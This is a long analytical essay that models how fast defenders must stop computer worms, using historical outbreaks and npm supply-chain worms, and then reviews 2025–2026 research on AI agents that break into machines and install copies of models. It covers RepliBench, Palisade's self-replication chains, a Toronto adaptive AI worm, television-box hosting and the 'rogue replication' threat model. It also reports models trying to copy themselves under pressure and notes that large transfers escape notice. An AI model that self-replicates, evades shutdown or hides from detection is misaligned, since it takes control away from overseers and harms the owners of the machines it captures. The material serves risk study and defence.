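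For other capture fractions, the limit is $\log_2((x - c)D_0/A_0)$ doublings, and each doubling takes $\ln 2/(a(A_0 + cD_0))$. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in an attack that originally doubles every 37 minutes.

| Change | Doublings available | Doubling time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 37 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| One intruder at the start instead of ten | 15.6 | 37 minutes | 9.6 hours |
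| Defenders twice as effective ($x = 3$) | 14.3 | 37 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| Half the attack rate | 12.3 | 74 minutes | 15.2 hours |
| Half of lost units captured ($c = 0.5$) | 13.3 | 74 minutes | 16.4 hours |
| Base twice as large | 13.3 | 18.5 minutes | 4.1 hours |

Doubling the defenders' effectiveness gives them little more than an extra hour to respond, while halving the attack rate gives them over seven extra hours. The attack rate did not affect who won when both sides fought from the start, but it matters a great deal when the defenders start late. A larger base leaves the defenders less time, because an attacker that picks targets at random hits the base more often.

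The two doubling times are less certain than they look. In *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and Brown compare the outbreak with a model curve whose growth rate is 1.6 per hour, which implies a doubling every 26 minutes and a limit of 5.3 hours. At that rate, the worm grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 37 minutes, so the published doubling time of 37 minutes may be a mistake. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds for only about the first 40 seconds, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. It then slowed because its own traffic was filling the networks. The real limit was therefore somewhat longer than 104 seconds, though Slammer still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

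Few computers can destroy an attacker, so in practice defenders patch flaws, clean machines and block traffic. Five large outbreaks show how quickly they have done this.

### How five outbreaks ended

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | A cutoff date in its own code |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
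| Witty, 2004 | At most 12,000 | Peaked after 45 minutes | It ran out of targets, then crashed its hosts |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | Doubled about every 75 minutes at first | Probably patches and network operators, over months |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 | Spread for about seven hours | A researcher activated a kill switch |

Defenders had plenty of warning about the Code Red worm. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the security firm eEye analyzed the first, slow-spreading version on the night of 13 July. The fast version began spreading on 19 July and infected 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to attack the White House website from the 20th of each month.

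In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The worm started spreading again on 1 August and had infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The share of patched machines rose from 32% to 64% only after this second outbreak began. Restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw, and Moore and colleagues report that many machines were infected while someone was installing the patch.

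Microsoft had also fixed the flaw that Slammer used, six months before the outbreak. Many sites began blocking the worm within an hour, and it was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that little important traffic needed. But by then it had already infected almost every machine it could. In their study of Slammer, Moore and colleagues conclude that the blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread. They add that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

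The Witty worm, which appeared on 19 March 2004, spread through a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems, so everyone it infected had installed software to protect their computer. The company had published the flaw and a fix only the day before. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, argue that if people this careful can't patch in time, security can't depend on users installing patches.

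Witty also had a head start. It was running on 110 machines within ten seconds, too many for random guessing, so its author must have prepared a list of targets or used machines he or she already controlled. With 12,000 vulnerable machines and $x = 1.5$, the defenders would have had 12.5 doublings if Witty had started from a single intruder, but starting from 110 left them fewer than six. Witty also overwrote random parts of its hosts' disks, and half of the infected machines had gone silent after twelve hours. Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the worm had crashed them.

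Mirai was much slower. It took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) counted 11,000 infected devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The 75-minute doubling time can't have held for that whole period, because at that rate Mirai would have grown from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in a little over three hours.

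At 75 minutes per doubling, the limit in the earlier example would be about 15 hours. But few owners could have noticed that their camera was infected, and there was often no easy way to patch it. Mirai held 200,000 to 300,000 devices for weeks and peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016, when a new version exploited a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom then patched its customers' routers, which probably explains much of the fall to about 100,000 infected devices by the end of February 2017. By then, one Colombian network had lost 98.5% of its infections since September, which suggests that its operator had stepped in. Defence could therefore work if it relied on a few network operators instead of millions of device owners.

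WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, struck on 12 May 2017. It reached at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) of its effect on Britain's health service. That evening a researcher activated a kill switch, a web address that made copies of the worm stop before they locked anything. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the switch as accidental and says it halted the attack after seven hours.

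Those hours made a difference. Of the 37 English hospital trusts that were infected and locked out of devices, 32 were in two regions, and health officials believe this was because the worm reached those regions early in the day. One person stopped a large worm within the kind of time limit the formula gives for Code Red, but only because the worm's author had left a way to stop it.

### How fast and how widely to block

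Blocking a worm can be much quicker than patching, because a filter only has to recognise the worm's traffic. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how fast such blocking would have to be. They released a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered over the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They ran each case at least 100 times. Because a few early hits by chance can make a worm spread much faster than average, they reported the level of infection after 24 hours that 95% of runs stayed below.

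They tried two kinds of blocking. With blacklisting, every machine ignores traffic from addresses known to be infected. With content filtering, every machine ignores traffic that contains the worm, whatever address it comes from.

Blacklisting kept infections below 1% only if each infected machine was on the list within 20 minutes. About one address in 12,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine finds a victim every 20 minutes on average. If other machines start ignoring it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one machine on average and the outbreak dies out. With any slower reaction, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine, and it does so within a day if the reaction takes two hours.

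With content filtering, defenders had two hours to respond, because the first detection is enough to block every copy of the worm. If they waited four hours, it infected half of the vulnerable machines.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time. At 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts a second but had only a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so its spread was equivalent to that of a worm making roughly 830 attempts a second in this simulation. A filter against it would have needed to act within a little over 2 minutes, which is close to the formula's result.

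All of this assumes that everyone blocks the worm at once. Moore and colleagues then placed the filters on a map of the internet from July 2001 and kept the two-hour reaction time. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 largest internet providers filtered traffic instead, it infected fewer than 5%. Filtering by the providers works better because they also carry traffic between other networks.

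Even a small gap in coverage is serious when a worm is fast. Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but they could not hold infections below 18% against a worm that made 100 attempts a second, however quickly they reacted. Without filters, such a worm doubles about every minute and a half. With them, it still doubles in a little over two hours, or about eleven times in a day, if the uncovered 1.1% of paths are spread evenly. Nearly complete blocking therefore gives defenders time to patch machines but doesn't contain the worm by itself.

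### Worms that spread through software publishing

More recent worms have spread through the accounts that programmers use to publish code. Most have used npm, the largest public store of JavaScript packages, which are code that programmers build into their own software. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches that person's machine for passwords and access keys. If it finds the keys to an npm account, it publishes infected versions of the packages that the account controls, which other people then install.

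On 15 September 2025, the security company Socket reported Shai-Hulud, the first of these worms to spread widely. A day later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security firm CrowdStrike that were briefly infected. By 23 September, the US cybersecurity agency's alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), put the number at more than 500. These counts depend on when researchers found the packages, so they don't give a doubling time.

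A worm like this is easier to stop than Slammer in one respect, because every infected package passes through npm. One company can do what would have taken 40 internet providers in 2001. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the infected packages were removed and npm tightened its publishing rules. But removing a package doesn't clean the machines that already installed it, and any stolen key works until its owner cancels it.

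In March 2026 one of these worms started from Trivy, a free security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Companies run Trivy inside the automated systems that build their software, and those systems often also hold the keys for publishing it. Aqua Security (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a mistake in Trivy's own build system.

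After the breach became public on 1 March, the defenders replaced their keys, but not all at once. In an advisory, ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, blames this for the attacks that followed. On 19 March the intruders published malicious versions of Trivy that stole keys from the systems running them. They then used stolen npm keys to launch CanisterWorm, which Likhith (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, describes as a direct continuation of the Trivy attack.

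Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) dates the first exposure on its download site to 18:24 UTC on 19 March. A researcher detected CanisterWorm at 20:45 UTC the next day, according to BeyondMachines' *TeamPCP hackers deploys CanisterWorm supply chain malware via compromised npm packages*. The attackers therefore took at most about 26 hours to turn a compromised scanner into a spreading worm. Docker and Aqua removed the last compromised copies from Docker's site on 23 March, two and a half days after the worm appeared. The worm reached 47 npm packages, according to Slashdot's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Spreads, Triggers Self-Spreading CanisterWorm Across 47 npm Packages*.

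Aqua's defenders had known about the intrusion for more than two weeks before the second attack. A response that starts in time can still fail if it leaves the attacker one working key, so defenders must also complete the response within the time limit.

A larger worm, ChainDrop, hit npm in August 2026. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (2026) gives a count three times as high, from the security firm Aikido. The attack began with keyv, a package downloaded 154 million times a week.

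Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the affected packages together have over two billion installs a month. That is about 2.8 million an hour. The number of machines at risk is much smaller, because many installs are repeat downloads by automated systems and many users stay on older versions. Even so, every hour that an infected version of a popular package stays up can expose a large number of machines.

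A filter can miss a worm that researchers have already documented. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026, after a break of 111 days, a known version of Shai-Hulud got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases. Later that month, a single worm hit both npm and PyPI, its Python equivalent, so both stores had to act. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that this worm became active when someone ran the infected code, rather than during installation, so a defender who checks only installation would miss it.

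In October, Trent (2026) wrote in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that one stolen account can lead to hundreds of infected packages within hours. If that is typical, the time limit for stopping these worms is closer to Code Red's than to Slammer's. People can meet it if they are on duty and have the authority to take packages down, but a worm released on a Friday night could easily spread out of control by morning.

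### Less warning before an outbreak

Defenders who can't react to a worm in time can still patch the flaw it exploits before it arrives. After the flaw was published, they had 24 days before the first version of Code Red, about six months before Slammer, and one day before Witty. WannaCry appeared about a month after the public leak of the attack code it used.

AI is shortening the time it takes to build a worm. On 10 September 2026, the security company Calif Research released a demonstration of WeWorm, which spreads between phones through calls on the messaging app WeChat. It works on iPhones and Android phones, and it infects a phone whether or not the owner answers. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Calif says its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in one more week. Calif says a worm on this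 scale used to take a larger team months. It also says AI can already do most of the work, while its own people decided what to target and how to test it safely.

WeWorm was a demonstration, so it shows how quickly a capable team can build such a worm but not how fast one would spread among the public. Calif's team also found the flaw on its own. If an attacker does the same, defenders get no published warning and can respond only after the worm is released, while infections are doubling.

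WeChat has more than a billion users, but a network that large allows only a few more doublings than a small one. With one infected phone among a billion and a defence with $x = 1.5$, the limit is about 29 doublings, compared with 16 for one infected computer among 100,000. Defenders would have a little over a day if the number of infected phones doubled every hour, and less than half an hour if it doubled every minute.

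## Can today's AI systems spread by taking over computers?

They can in laboratories. In experiments published in 2026, AI systems broke into computers and installed working copies of a model on them, and some of those copies broke into further computers. The targets had planted weaknesses and nobody defended them, so the results don't show whether defenders would beat such an attacker. As of October 2026, the researchers who ran these experiments had reported no case outside a laboratory.

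To spread this way, an AI system has to break into a machine and install a working copy of itself that can repeat the process. Slammer did this with a program that fitted into a single network packet, but it could exploit only the one flaw its author had chosen. An AI system can look for whatever weaknesses a machine has, but it is far larger. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can take up more than 100 gigabytes. The copy also needs software to run the model, a harness (the program that lets the model issue commands and keep notes), and usually a powerful graphics processor, or GPU.

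### Testing one step at a time

Early research studied these steps separately. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In this threat model, AI agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights from where they are stored, getting a copy running on another computer, and keeping it there. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. RepliBench scored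 each task separately, so the results don't show whether a model could combine them to replicate itself.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only installation, giving an AI agent direct access to the target machine. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B (one whose weights anyone can download) copied itself in 70% of attempts. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 17 models for its July 2025 risk report, and none completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. Copying also often failed because software was missing or the new machine ran a different system.

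### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the steps together in May 2026. They gave an agent the address of a server running a web application with one planted weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, get login details, copy a model and its harness to the server, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a test question.

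| Model | Broke in | Installed a working copy | The same, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | – | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |

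The first two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task, and someone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse. These columns are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could get from an open-weight model.

Opus 4 broke in every time but installed a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 installed one in 29 of 36. Nearly all of the improvement was in installation, which is ordinary system administration: moving large files, adding missing software and starting a server. Models are getting better at this kind of work for legitimate reasons.

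The 81% for Opus 4.6 is how often it succeeded in installing a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which stay with the companies that run them, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. An attacker that started with Opus 4.6 would have a very capable first generation, followed by generations of Qwen that succeed far less often.

### Copies that make copies

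Air and colleagues tested whether a copy can repeat the process. They saved the state of a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over, then had the copy on it attack a new target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a chain with one try at each hop would complete all three about once in a thousand times.

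The copies gained full control of the target in 94% of runs at the second hop and 96% at the third, compared with 64% at the first. They failed more often when installing the next copy, which lowered the overall success rate. The targets also differed from hop to hop, and with only 9, 10 and 6 successes, some of the drop may be due to chance.

An attacker with a low success rate can still spread if it can keep trying. The reproduction number is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy replaces itself if it gets about 16 attempts. At 33%, the rate Qwen3.6-27B achieved, it needs three.

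Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the first copy a single instruction, and each copy passed it on to the next. They ended the run after three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes, but the last copy was working and could have continued.

That is about 54 minutes per hop. Each copy attacked only one machine, so the run produced a chain rather than a growing population. If every copy kept attacking at that pace and succeeded 27–33% of the time, the population would double every two to three hours. To keep growing, it would need an endless supply of equally vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, and someone to provide their addresses, as the researchers did here.

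### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a traditional worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The team, led from the University of Toronto, set up an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and household-style devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a published software flaw or a mistake like a default password.

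In each of 15 runs, the team released one copy of the worm, with no information about the network, and let it run for seven days without intervening. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed copies of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. On average, the worm took over 70% of the network's 33 machines. The paper gives this share as 73.8%, but it divides the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses identified instead of by the number of machines.

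Only 44% of the worm's attempts gained administrator control. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm had chosen a suitable method but made errors in the attack code, such as bad syntax or wrong settings. It made up for this because different copies could return to the same machine and try something else.

Three of the machines had flaws that researchers disclosed after the worm's model finished training. The worm read the published advisories and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would not stop this worm, because it can exploit another, including one made public that week.

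Installation went more smoothly here than in Palisade's tests, succeeding on 88% of the machines the worm controlled. One reason is that Guan and colleagues built special tools for installing copies, because the model kept making mistakes without them. Palisade's agents used general-purpose harnesses and had to work out more of the procedure themselves.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is far slower than Slammer or Code Red. Each target required hundreds of queries to the model to explore the machine, plan, and write attack code.

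### Only some machines can run the model

Most of the machines the Toronto worm captured could not run its model, which needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A copy on a camera or an old server can still attack its neighbours, but it has to send every query to a machine that runs the model. Capturing more cameras gives the worm more places to attack from but does not increase the number of queries it can process.

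Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on captured GPUs, and five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. In the 15 main runs, however, the model ran entirely on a shared pool of 30 laboratory GPUs. Each run could have the model process about ten requests at once, roughly what a worm could do after capturing a few GPUs.

The main runs had a single point of failure, although the design is meant to have none. The copies sent their questions back through their parents to the first machine, which passed them to the pool, so shutting down that machine would have cut off every copy's access to the model.

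The researchers tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator access to the GPU machines. It got its own model running in 22 of 32 attempts. In 30 of 32 attempts on the same machines, it installed a copy that relied on an outside model.

This may explain why the number of machines the worm held rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, when an unopposed worm should grow exponentially at first. With a fixed supply of answers, the worm could work on only so many targets at once, however many machines it held. Another possible reason is that the network was small and the easiest targets fell first. Either way, the curve doesn't show how a worm would grow if it depended on the GPUs it captured.

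A short calculation shows how much slower that could be. Let $M$ be the number of captured machines that run the model, and suppose each supports enough attacks to take $\alpha$ new machines a day. If a fraction $g$ of the machines have suitable GPUs and the worm gets its model running on a fraction $s$ of those, then while targets are plentiful

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = gs\alpha M, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{gs\alpha}.$$

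In the Toronto network $g = 5/33$ and $s = 0.69$, so $gs$ is about 0.10. The worm would take about ten times as long to double as one that could run its model on every machine it took over. If only 1% of machines had suitable GPUs, it would take about 145 times as long.

Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them large enough to run their model. But relatively few internet-facing servers have one of these GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread in practice is probably finding GPU servers that an open-weight model can both reach and break into. Smaller models would make this easier because they can run on more machines.

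### Television boxes as hosts

Anthropic's October 2026 study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), tested the cheapest machines that might be able to run a model, using household devices, which are often poorly secured. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

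At that speed, an answer of 300 tokens takes about 13 minutes. If each target needed 300 such answers, in line with the hundreds of queries in the Toronto experiment, the boxes would take nearly three days per target and about 40 days to collect the 15 boxes for a second group. A worm that kept meeting the same model of box could reuse its first successful attack and spread much faster.

量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports an estimate that a network of two million hijacked television boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. A real criminal network called Kimwolf reached that size. The boxes' combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, or one H100 for every 50,000 boxes. The estimate assumes 80,000 tokens a second in total, but the measured speed gives about 52,000, which would equal even fewer H100s.

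Smaller models need less hardware, and Zhou and Freeman found that such models can often install a model on an unfamiliar machine. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In other tests, notes passed down from earlier generations raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%, 量子位 reports.

In a test of the whole process, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was stronger than the model it spread, as Claude was in Palisade's tests. The researchers had also left a maintenance port open without a password, so they treat these results as an upper bound.

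Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but still make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect a worm built on such models to have a doubling time of days. In the earlier example of ten intruders among 100,000 computers, defenders had 12.3 doublings in which to act, which is more than five weeks at three days per doubling. But household devices have few defenders, as the Mirai outbreak showed.

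### The attack rate, the capture fraction and the missing exchange ratio

These experiments give rough values for two of the three numbers that decide a fight in the model, of which the attack rate $a$ is the less certain. The Toronto worm took over 3.3 machines a day on average, and Palisade's fastest demonstration took over one every 54 minutes. Both rates depended on every target having a weakness the attacker could exploit. If only one machine in ten had such a weakness, the attacker would waste much of its time on the other nine.

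The capture fraction $c$ is the number of new copies per machine taken over, so it is easier to estimate. Its value varies widely depending on what counts as a copy.

| Experiment | New attackers per machine taken over ($c$) |
|---|---|
| Toronto worm, all copies | 0.88 |
| Toronto worm, only copies that run the model | About 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6 installing Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B installing itself | 0.57 |
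| Qwen3.5-122B installing itself, first hop | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-122B installing itself, third hop | 0.07 |

The second row assumes that the worm breaks into GPU machines at the same rate as other machines. Every target in Palisade's tests could run the model, so their figures would also be lower on an ordinary network.

None of the experiments measured the exchange ratio $x$. The Toronto network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody looking for intruders. Palisade's targets had no defensive layers, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's tests left out some security steps. Since nobody removed any copies, $x$ was zero by design, and an attacker that loses no copies grows whenever its capture fraction is above zero.

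The Toronto figures do show roughly how good a defence would have to be. Suppose a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, so the worm makes $1/p$ attempts for each machine it takes. If defenders trace and remove the attacking machine after a fraction $q$ of all attempts, then $x = q/p$. They need $x$ above $c$, which means

$$q > cp.$$

With $p = 0.44$ and $c = 0.88$, defenders would have to remove the attacker after at least 39% of its attempts. If the worm succeeded 90% of the time, that minimum would rise to 79%. An AI worm that often fails gives defenders more chances to catch it, but it will fail less often as models improve.

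### Objections and replies

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said the environments in Palisade's tests were "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports O'Reilly's view that the work is valuable, but that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

Air and colleagues accept much of this. Their web applications each had one simple weakness and stored login details where real applications rarely do. They reply that their contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research is already improving the break-ins. This answers the objection that the tests were too easy to be informative, but it doesn't show how well the whole process would work against a company that was watching for attacks.

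An AI system that copies itself to another computer should be fairly easy to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes, and a server that starts running a language model uses its GPU in an unusual way. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI, and that the agents in their study moved the files by several different methods. Making a new copy also takes only 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant put the median time to detect an intruder at ten days. Such a large transfer would attract the least attention at companies that run many models, which are also the best targets because they have the most GPUs.

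Guan and colleagues concede that their network was a worst case, because every machine could reach every other. In answers published with the paper, they write that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm. They regard the 44% success rate and the lack of concealment as limits of their prototype and its model, and expect the success rate to rise. They chose not to give the worm any tools for hiding.

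An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers criminals who use AI to speed up familiar attacks a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) says the threat is less novel than it seems. Criminals have hijacked large numbers of household devices without AI since Mirai. But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns that AI systems will soon be able to copy themselves to thousands of computers, and that no one will then be able to shut them down.

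Ladish's warning also depends on whether an AI system would start spreading without instructions. Palisade instructed the agents in its tests to copy themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute saw success rates on self-replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it reported no spontaneous attempts. In a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system for managing servers. A criminal who deliberately released a worm would not need a model that spreads without instructions.

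### Outside the laboratory

Attackers already use AI to break into computers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation in which its Claude Code agent did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. The agent did not copy itself, and it depended on a model that Anthropic ran and could cut off.

Guan and colleagues state that their prototype has never run outside its isolated network. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Neither team, nor Air and colleagues, reports a case of an AI system spreading outside a laboratory by installing its own model on captured machines. Such a case could take time to discover, particularly if the worm spread slowly and ran on television boxes.

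## What changes if the attacker improves as it grows?

If the attacker improves over time, a defender who can win today may be unable to win next year. Suppose defenders destroy three attackers for each unit they lose, every lost unit joins the attacker, and that ratio halves every six months. The defenders can contain the attacker for only about nine and a half months. If the attacker improves as its numbers grow, a small group can die out while a larger group of the same attackers keeps growing. AI agents have shown signs of both kinds of improvement, but nobody has measured how much either would change a real outbreak.

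### An exchange ratio that falls with time

In contact fighting, defenders can win only while $x$ is above $c$. Suppose $c$ stays fixed while $x$ starts at $x_0$ and halves every $h$ months. It falls to $c$ after

$$t^* = h\log_2\frac{x_0}{c}$$

months. With $x_0 = 3$, $c = 1$ and $h = 6$, that is 9.5 months. This formula and the figures that follow from it are calculations made here, and the six-month halving time is an assumption.

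Defenders can improve too. If the attackers' progress alone would halve $x$ every $h_A$ months, and the defenders' progress alone would double it every $h_D$ months, the two rates subtract:

$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_A} - \frac{1}{h_D}.$$

| Attackers alone would halve $x$ every | Defenders alone would double $x$ every | Time until $x$ falls from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | No improvement | 9.5 months |
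| 6 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 38 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9.5 months |

Defenders who improve half as fast as the attackers last twice as long as defenders who don't improve at all. If both sides then double their pace, the time the defenders last drops from 19 months back to 9.5, because the gap between the two rates also doubles.

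Starting with twice the exchange ratio, or half the capture fraction, gives defenders only one more halving time, which is six months here. The deadline also comes sooner if there are already many attackers. A base of 1,000 needs $x$ above 1.1 to beat 100 of them, and $x$ falls below 1.1 after 8.7 months.

Progress may also speed up, for example if attackers use each improvement to find the next one. If each halving takes half as long as the one before, a defence that starts at $x = 3$ lasts 7.8 months instead of 9.5, and one that starts at $x = 24$ lasts 11.5 months instead of 27.5. A large initial advantage therefore adds much less time against an attacker whose progress accelerates.

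No one knows how fast $x$ is changing for AI attackers. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025. The ability to complete longer tasks probably helps an attacker, but there is no known way to convert task length into an exchange ratio, and defenders can use the same models.

Defenders may even have better models than attackers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If attackers have to rely on open-weight models, a constant lag raises $x$ but doesn't make it keep growing. The lag also helps only if defenders use their better models during it, and the slow patching before Code Red's second outbreak is a reason to doubt that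 they would.

### The Allee effect

Many animals survive or reproduce better in larger populations. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing poisonous colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical population size, below which the population declines and above which it grows.

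Most of the population models earlier in this account lack such a threshold. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, ten predators grow at the same percentage rate as a thousand if they face the same number of prey. An attacker with a strong Allee effect can be bound to die out when it has ten members but impossible to stop once it has a thousand.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that take over computing resources and use them to run more agents. The paper counts an agent only once it is active and can help add others, so a copied file of model weights doesn't count, and a controller with its subagents counts as one agent.

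Suppose first that the agents work separately. In each interval of length $\tau$, every agent makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability $p_1$ and then adds $\kappa$ agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members. With $A$ for the number of agents,

$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = A(\kappa p_1 - \mu).$$

The population grows if $p_1$ is above $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it is below. Doubling $A$ doubles both gains and losses, so there is no critical population size.

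Now let all the agents work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(A)$ and then adds $\kappa$ agents for each existing one:

$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = A\,[\kappa p(A) - \mu].$$

If $p(A)$ rises with $A$, a population that is too small to grow may have a larger version that can.

To find how $p$ depends on $A$, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. If each step offers $B$ choices, looking one step further ahead takes about $B$ times as much work. They assume that each further step also solves a fixed share of the cases that were still failing. It follows that each doubling of the work removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. If agents divide the search between them and share what they find, work is proportional to $A$, and

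$$p(A) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{A}{A_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate measured in a test with $A_{\text{ref}}$ agents. The exponent $\beta$, the collaboration gain, measures how much the group benefits from more members.

Setting $p(A)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$, the success rate at which gains match losses, gives the critical population size:

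$$A_{\text{crit}} = A_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

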